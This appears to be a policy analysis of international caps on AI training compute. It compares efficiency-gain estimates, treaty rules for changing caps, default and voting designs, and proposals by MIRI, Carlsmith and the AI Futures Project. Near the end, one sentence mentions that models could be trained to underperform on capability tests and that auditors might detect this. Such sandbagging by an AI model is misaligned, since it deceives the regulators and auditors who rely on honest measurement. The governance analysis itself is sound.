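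Estimates of the general rate of efficiency gains in training vary widely. Using 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models and found that methods shared across the field made training 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5 times a year.

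*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a newer figure, based on the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a hard science test. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, efficiency improves by a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. This figure measures the cost of using models, which matters less for a training cap, but it is close to the older estimate for pre-training.

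Other recent estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and compared models' scores on it with their training compute. Their central estimate is sixfold a year. Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho gave a best guess of tenfold, which includes the improvements developers make after pre-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted lines through the models that had reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. The median line implies 16-fold progress a year, and a weighted average implies 60-fold. MIRI forecast 20-fold progress for the following year.

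At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates a factor of about 1.6 a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range given | What 10^24 FLOP does after two years | Cap that would hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6 | none | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Anson Ho and others, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
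| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 | 10^26 | 10^22 |
| MIRI, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^21 |

The ranges are wide because each estimate rests on few models. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Fitting a line through a handful of points can give absurd results, such as the 30,000-fold a year that Epoch AI mentions. The three model families that Ho and colleagues used gave estimates of fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold.

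By MIRI's own forecast, its cap would lose most of its margin before the treaty started. MIRI expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into force. After two years of twentyfold annual gains in training efficiency, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of 4 × 10^26 today, which is within a factor of three of the rough estimate for the largest existing models.

### Whether progress would continue under a cap

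These rates come from years in which training runs were growing quickly, and a cap would stop that growth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much compute individual improvements save. Earlier work had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000, or about 2.5 times a year. For small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than a hundredfold, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

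The difference comes mostly from improvements that help more at larger scales. In their experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM, an older design, to reach an easy target, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. If future improvements behave like this, a cap would make them less useful. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly predicts that research effort will yield less when compute is fixed or grows slowly.

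The finding rests on experiments with runs below about 10^18 FLOP, whose trends Gundlach and colleagues extended to 10^23. Developers already use transformers at 10^24, so a cap there would preserve the gains they have made and block only those that need larger runs. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the measured progress came from better training data, which may depend less on scale, and notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

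On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the best models have gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that with training compute held fixed, better methods alone would still add about 0.3 points a year, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. They had too little data to test whether these gains depend on the scale of training, so the true figure under a cap may be lower. At 0.3 points a year, a cap would slow progress at the frontier by nearly half, and by more if the true figure is lower, but would not stop it.

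The pace would also depend on the level of the cap. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to their large training compute, but find much larger compute savings below the frontier. In data through March 2025, the compute that major developers needed to reach one modest test score fell 50-fold. A cap of 10^24 would put every new model below the frontier, where developers can use known methods and, unless inspectors stop them, the answers of stronger existing models.

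Training a small model on a stronger model's answers can bring it closer to the stronger model, but Epoch AI observes that this does not let developers go beyond their best existing model. So a cap far below the frontier would probably loosen quickly until new models approached the ability of existing ones, and more slowly after that. If existing models are safe enough to leave in use, as MIRI believes, the early loosening is less alarming than one would think from the numbers. A cap near today's frontier would have no such early phase, and progress, though slower, would lead straight to abilities that nobody has tested.

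### Holding ability constant

If the parties want the cap to permit the same abilities every year, they have to lower it as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^23 after two years. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, the cap would have to fall to 10^22 in the same period, the level below which MIRI's draft lets anyone train freely.

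A lower cap would also be harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, could perform 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in about twelve weeks at full speed. At sixfold progress, they could do the equivalent run in about three weeks. Peter Barnett expects that if progress continues, a single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and that controlling compute would then probably be infeasible.

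The other way to slow the loosening is to restrict the research behind it, as MIRI's draft does by limiting monitored runs to algorithms that predate the treaty. MIRI acknowledges that this is a further gamble, because nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP and the approach depends on forbidden research staying too weak to produce a superintelligence within that limit. Peter Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would require some restrictions on research, and he considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

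Without such restrictions, keeping the cap's number fixed has the same effect as raising the cap regardless of what the parties learn. In the model, u and s both equal 1 once the cap has loosened enough, and at the base numbers the value of the low start falls from 13 to 8. But developers recover some of the delayed benefits sooner, which slightly reduces the loss from starting low.

Keeping the cap's effect constant requires a cut every year, and cuts are what companies and competing states resist most. If the parties had an 80% chance of agreeing each annual cut, they would have only a 51% chance of making all of the first three. In the Whaling Commission, a blocking minority could keep a limit of zero in place for decades. In a compute treaty, the same minority could loosen the cap by blocking the yearly cut, without having to win a vote for a higher number.

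## Rules for changing a cap after it is set

The treaty's rules for changing the cap determine whether a minority can block a yearly cut. Starting with a low cap lets the parties benefit from later research only if those rules allow them to change the cap in response to it.

### Changing the cap under MIRI's draft

In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, two bodies share the decision to change a threshold. A technical body, led by a Director-General, monitors training and proposes changes. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, appoints the Director-General and sets overall policy. The Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

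The Director-General can change a FLOP threshold immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either member can refuse approval.

Scher and colleagues favor this arrangement because a small number of deciders can react quickly and a consensus rule protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them. But the same rule makes it harder to tighten a cap that has become too loose.

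Suppose American tests suggest that models trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP are dangerous, and the Director-General cuts the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 that day. China doubts the evidence and refuses to approve the cut, so the old cap returns on day 31. The draft leaves open whether the Director-General could then order the same cut again. China could presumably veto the new order, but it could not dismiss the Director-General for issuing it, because a recall is a Council decision and the United States could block it.

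The United States could also get its lower cap by refusing to approve runs. Inspectors from either country may block any run above 10^22 FLOP, so the United States could block every run above 10^23 and impose that limit on Chinese developers as well as its own. China could retaliate by blocking everything above 10^22. The formal rule makes lowering the cap as hard as raising it, but in practice either member acting alone can limit training to 10^22 FLOP. Smaller runs don't need approval, so a further cut would require both members to agree.

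If China thinks a cap of 10^25 FLOP would be safe and the United States does not, the United States refuses and the cap stays where it is. However, the emergency power can also raise the cap, and a Director-General might argue for a temporary rise if a state outside the treaty seemed close to a dangerous system. In thirty days at full speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A temporary rise is harder to undo than a temporary cut because the models trained under it remain after it lapses. American inspectors could still refuse the runs, but it would be safer if the emergency power could only lower the cap.

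A member that loses such a dispute can leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters. That requirement would be hard to enforce against either of the two founding members, so a threat to leave would influence any argument about the cap.

### What evidence would lift the restrictions

The technical body may test any model trained legally under the treaty, and the results inform decisions about changing the thresholds. These tests can show that a run of 10^24 FLOP has become more dangerous, perhaps because of better algorithms or a new way of prompting an old model. They provide much less evidence about whether a run of 10^25 FLOP would be safe, since nobody may do one without an exception. Routine testing under the draft therefore mostly helps in deciding whether to lower the thresholds.

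For lifting the restrictions, Scher and colleagues suggest these conditions, whose details they leave open to debate:

- a strong field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) with a record of solving problems over several years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
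- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

World leaders might add others, such as a plan for mass unemployment. These conditions come from the explanation of the treaty, not from its articles on reviews and revisions.

These conditions suit a decision about whether to build superintelligence, but they are a poor guide to whether the cap should rise from 10^24 to 10^25. A regulator could have good evidence that the next step is safe even though none of the conditions has been met. Unless the parties agree on separate tests for smaller steps, u, the chance that they raise the cap after good news, will be low. An all-party review conference every three years would be a natural occasion for such tests, but it is too infrequent for the cuts that offset gains in training efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, the effective compute allowed under a fixed cap grows 27-fold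 between conferences.

### Two procedures already in use

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list through an adjustment, which binds every party without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, and the parties may base adjustments on the panels' findings. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries voting and the other countries voting.

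The procedure worked quickly by the standards of treaties. The original protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1990, eighteen months after the protocol took effect, the parties agreed to phase out these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996. By then the evidence of damage was stronger, and manufacturers were finding substitutes that made the cuts cheaper. A compute treaty might not benefit from similar developments.

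An adjustment still takes about a year at best, because parties must receive the proposal six months before the meeting and the decision takes effect six months after the official notice. A year's delay was acceptable for CFCs, which build up slowly, but it is longer than the recent lag between the best closed models and comparable open-weight ones.

The European Union's AI Act has a faster procedure for changing a compute threshold, though crossing it triggers duties rather than a ban. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risks. To keep up with better algorithms or hardware, the European Commission can amend that number through a delegated act, which needs no new legislation. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three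 months.

The Commission can also treat a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is not one. Officials can therefore correct a mistake about one model without changing the threshold for everybody.

| Procedure | Who can begin it | If the decision-makers disagree | Shortest time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, emergency change | Director-General | The old cap returns after thirty days | Immediately |
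| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | Any party | The old schedule stays, unless a two-thirds majority with both groups agrees | About a year |
| EU AI Act, delegated act | European Commission | The new threshold takes effect unless Parliament or the governments muster a majority against it | About three months |

A compute treaty could combine the emergency power with the European default, so that the Director-General's cut would stay in force unless both Council members rejected it. One member could then no longer let a justified cut lapse. But the rule would give one official a lot of power over two rival states, and neither is likely to accept it without a say in choosing that official.

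### What happens when nobody agrees

Parties can write into the cap what happens if they take no action. A cap with a fixed term expires unless they renew it. A scheduled cap rises by a set amount on set dates unless they stop it. A fixed cap stays until they agree that the evidence justifies a rise.

The two-period model can compare these. Let a be the chance that the parties make whatever change the evidence calls for, and suppose as before that they have an even chance of learning the truth while the low cap holds. If the cap rises by default, a safe range always opens, which is worth 18 on average, but a dangerous one opens too unless the parties learn of the danger and act. The low start is then worth

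18 − 0.1D(1 − 0.5a)

If the cap stays in place by default, a dangerous range never opens, but a safe range opens only if the parties learn that it is safe and raise the cap. The low start is then worth 9a. The table uses a = 0.7 and assumes that the parties never move the cap against the evidence.

| Loss if dangerous (D) | Start high, harm permanent | Start low, cap rises by default | Start low, cap stays by default |
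|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18.5 | 15.4 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 6.3 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | −77.5 | −47 | 6.3 |

The two defaults are equally good when D is 180, whatever the values of a and q. At that point, the expected harm from opening the range without further information equals the expected benefit. The best default is therefore the one the parties would choose if they never learned anything more. They can choose it without settling how well their political process works, as long as that process works equally well in both directions.

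Expiry and scheduled rises have the same value in this simple model, but they can fail in different ways. When a cap expires, the whole overhang becomes available at once. If one member refuses to renew, the world goes from a strict limit to none. The parties could reduce this danger by having an expired cap revert to a fallback limit, such as the compute of today's largest models.

A scheduled rise releases the same capacity in steps, and the parties can look for trouble after each one. The risk is that a dangerous step goes ahead because the evidence arrives too late or one member refuses to act on it. The gap between steps should therefore be long enough for researchers to study the models from the previous step. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a rate of increase that regulators can change. Regulators might slow the rise as models approach a dangerous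 capability, hold the cap there for as long as this helps safety research, and then let it rise again. The essay also suggests that rises could continue until practical obstacles, such as communication delays between chips, make larger runs unworkable.

The fixed cap has the opposite problem. It can keep safe and useful models illegal for decades because nobody can prove they are safe, or because a member benefits from the ban.

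Algorithmic progress loosens a fixed cap, so parties who wanted to hold permitted ability constant could schedule the cap to fall, for example by two-thirds each year, unless they agreed to keep it unchanged. A member could then no longer loosen the cap by blocking a vote to lower it. If training efficiency grew only 1.6-fold a year, the permitted ability after three years would match what about a seventh of the original cap allowed at the start. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the cap would still have loosened 37-fold over those three years. The parties could correct the schedule using an annual measurement of training efficiency, but the people making the measurement would face heavy lobbying.

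### Different majorities for raising and lowering

The Whaling Commission's three-quarters rule applied to any new catch limit, higher or lower. A compute treaty could instead make the cap easier to lower than to raise. To illustrate the effect, suppose that each of two Council members independently supports a rise with probability 0.8 if the parties have learned that the range is safe, and 0.2 if they have learned that it is dangerous. If the parties learn nothing, the cap stays the same.

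| Rule for raising the cap | Rise after good news | Rise after bad news | Low start, D = 100 | Low start, D = 200 | Low start, D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both members must agree | 0.64 | 0.04 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Either member is enough | 0.96 | 0.36 | 6.8 | 5.0 | −9.4 |

The double veto does slightly worse when the possible loss is moderate and much better when it is large. At D = 100, starting high is worth 12.5, more than either rule. Real members would not judge independently, because the same commercial pressure or frightening incident would affect both. That would make the rules more alike than they appear in the table.

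The Council can also grow, and each new member would have a veto. If five members each support a justified change with probability 0.8, all five would agree only about a third of the time. This is a serious weakness when the change is a cut to the cap.

A rule that let any one member lower the cap would keep the others from blocking a cut, but a government could then lower the cap to harm a rival's companies and veto every attempt to restore it. One remedy is to let a single member impose a six-month cut but require some agreement among members to extend it. Six months would be long enough to test the evidence, and a cut prompted by a false alarm would last only that long.

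Some proposals would also limit how fast a computer may run, which affects whether a cut to the cap can take effect in time to stop a run already under way. Koopmanschap and Barten report ceilings of 10^19 FLOP per second in *A Narrow Path* and 10^20 in Aguirre's plan. The lower ceiling is roughly the speed of 10,000 H100s running at full capacity. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly four months, so even a slow emergency procedure could interrupt it. A run of 10^25 would take less than two weeks.

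### A ceiling that rises as information arrives

*Technology Speed Limits*, by Koh and Sanguanmoo, comes closest to a formal theory of adjustable caps. It models one regulator and one firm, such as an AI company, that can scale up a new technology.

The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody is certain which. The model has two state variables, the technology's level and the date. Information can arrive when either increases, so the firm can learn by scaling up or by waiting. In the model, the level can never fall, so scaling up is irreversible.

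The firm wants to expand more than society does, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. It also knows at least as much as the regulator. The regulator could use taxes, fees, bans or a mixture, and base them on everything the firm has done so far.

An adaptive speed limit is one rule for changing a cap. It sets a ceiling on the level of the technology at each date, and the firm pays no penalty below the ceiling and a prohibitive one above it. The regulator sets the ceiling at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself, using only the information she has. The ceiling therefore rises after reassuring information and stays the same after worrying information.

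As an example that is not from the paper, suppose there is an 80% chance that the technology is beneficial. In each of two periods, society gains 1 from full expansion if the technology is beneficial and loses 3 if it is harmful.

1. Expanding at once is worth 0.2 a period on average, or 0.4 in total.
2. If a period of waiting will reveal the truth, staying at zero and expanding only after good news is worth 0.8. The first ceiling is therefore zero.
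3. If waiting reveals nothing, but a tenth of the full expansion reveals everything, the first ceiling is a tenth. This brings 0.02 in the first period. In the second, it brings 0.8 from full expansion after good news, minus 0.06 for the tenth that nobody can undo after bad news, for a total of 0.76.
4. If neither waiting nor a small expansion would reveal anything, the ceiling allows full expansion immediately.

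A firm that kept all the gains but bore only a third of the harm would expect 0.6 per period from expanding at once, or 1.2 in total. It would expand at once even when waiting would reveal the truth, so a cap is useful for making it wait.

The regulator does not know what the firm knows or exactly how biased it is. In their first theorem, which is about robustness, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst case across all these possibilities than the adaptive speed limit.

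If the firm knows no more than the regulator, she can do no better than if she controlled the technology herself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The harder part of the proof is showing that the speed limit always achieves at least as much. If a better-informed firm stops below the ceiling, it must have a reason to hold back, and that reason is at least as strong for society, which is less keen to expand than the firm.

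The second theorem is about whether the regulator would keep to her policy. A policy is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no other policy for the remaining periods does at least as well in every case and better in some. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and robust in the sense of the first theorem.

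Other robust policies can fail this test if a firm changes its behaviour to influence a regulator who cannot commit herself, if events rule out the cases that made the policy look sensible, or if the regulator loses her reason to carry out a threat once the technology has advanced. The restriction to finite levels is harmless for a treaty, which could list the permitted caps as 10^24, 10^25 and so on.

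Both theorems also hold if people can reduce the harm over time. In that version, a harmful technology can become beneficial at some rate, which is no faster at higher levels.

These are good arguments for a ceiling that never rises further than the evidence justifies and leaves firms free to go slower, but they do not show that the first ceiling should be low. In the example, the first ceiling allows anything from no expansion to full expansion, depending on where information comes from.

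The model also omits most of what makes a treaty difficult. It has one regulator, so no partner can veto a change or leave. Nobody can cheat, because the penalty for crossing the ceiling always applies. The regulator always acts for society and never yields to companies or voters. Time-consistency means she has no good reason to abandon her policy, but in the whaling and carbon cases, governments delayed or abandoned changes for bad reasons. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide them and how to enforce them.

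The model differs from the AI case in two other ways. In the model, a technology is either beneficial at every level or harmful at every level, whereas the main worry about AI is that training is safe up to some point and catastrophic beyond it. The model's ceiling also never has to fall, because it limits the technology itself rather than a proxy such as FLOP.

### Building the brakes first

A rival strategy is to prepare the means of stopping before using them. In a March 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues that it is especially important for governments to have the option of restraining AI if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He calls this "building the brakes". For a compute cap, it would mean registering chips, agreeing on inspections and rehearsing a halt, while keeping the cap near the frontier.

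Carlsmith prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability, with a real procedure for approving the next level, to a single pause that ends when someone solves the problem. He also criticises advocates who would lift restrictions only after a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus, because delay has risks of its own.

His rough numbers suggest a different test for raising a cap. If about 0.75% of people die each year, and the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is about 0.1%, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He expects the first few years of delay to pass this test easily. Under such a rule, the parties would ask each year how much another year of delay would lower the risk, and they could raise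 the cap even if some danger remained.

He also expects approval to be the hardest part of international restraint. Inside one country, a neutral regulator can examine a company's confidential evidence that its next model is safe. Between rival countries, examiners may pass those secrets to the other side, which could use them in hidden projects. MIRI's draft has this problem, because the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives. Each side might prefer a cap that never rises to one that rises only after it has revealed its best methods. Evidence of danger would usually be easier to share, because a government can demonstrate what a model does without explaining how it was trained.

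Carlsmith is more hopeful about cooperation than many people who see AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have a reason to race if the rival is racing, but if it holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so you may prefer to hold back too. Brakes that each side can verify could make mutual restraint more likely.

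For the strategy to beat a low first cap, warning must come before the danger has spread, governments must act on it, and the halt must work within months. The earlier formula for starting high gives the strategy's value in the two-period model. Suppose good preparation reduces the share of harm that a cut cannot prevent from 60% to 30%, the parties have a 0.8 chance of discovering the danger, and c is the chance that they then stop. With D at 200, starting high is worth 2.5 + 11.2c. A low start with perfect politics is worth 9, so starting high is better if c is above about 0.58. With D at 1,000, starting high is worth −21.5 even if the parties always stop.

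The AI Futures Project gives practical reasons why c might be low for anyone who waits for a milestone. Governments may change their minds, or AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees it has reached the chosen one. A low cap would need inspections and chip registers too, so the disagreement is over whether to restrict training while these are being built.

Algorithmic progress limits how long controls on compute would work. Carlsmith calculates that if the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would take about four and a half years. He therefore expects compute controls to delay rogue developers by a few years at least, but not decades, and suggests designing the controls to tighten as algorithms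 improve.

### Limits that rise with time or measured risk

The AI Futures Project's proposals for the United States include several ways to adjust a limit without renegotiating it. The project says these proposals would broadly suit an international agreement too. It would begin with the simplest, a temporary halt in which companies use all their compute to serve customers, and replace that as soon as something better was ready.

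One replacement is the set of minimum compute shares described earlier, for outside customers and for published safety research. Regulators would measure the abilities of companies' internal models and change the shares if progress was too fast. The safety share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little damage if companies misused it, and rise once auditors saw that it produced safety research and little else. This requires honest measurement, but a company could train its models to underperform on tests. The group thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks.

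Another option limits the models that companies may use to automate AI research. The group's best guess is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The limit rises as models age, without a council vote. It would slow progress most if AI systems were improving themselves rapidly, which is when the group thinks slowing down matters most. It depends on auditors being able to tell whether a model is helping with AI research or doing ordinary programming.

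A training cap could use this mechanism. For example, a treaty could forbid any run more than three times as large as the largest model that people had used widely for a year. The cap could then never rise more than about threefold a year, and each rise would follow a year of experience with real users. A serious incident would pause the one-year count. Like any scheduled rise, this would fail if a dangerous model looked harmless for its first year, and it would not offset better algorithms.

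In the long run, the group prefers to cap risk itself, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month for each company. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and a company that made its models safer could advance faster. Of these proposals, this one ties permission to advance most directly to evidence. But the assessors would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, while the companies they assess try to persuade them that it is low. The group concedes that a hostile or incompetent government could abuse such a system more easily than a compute limit, because a biased judgement is harder to prove than a false compute measurement.

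The group's domestic version would also depend on China's behaviour. The United States could tighten its cap if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China accelerated. That may be sensible for a country acting alone, which the group thinks could pause for roughly a year before China caught up. In a treaty, the same rule would let each side use any suspicion about the other to argue for a higher limit. The group expects an international agreement to last much longer, possibly for decades, so it worries more about what would happen when the agreement ended. It proposes mutually assured compute destruction, under which the parties would also lose their stockpiled chips if the agreement collapsed.
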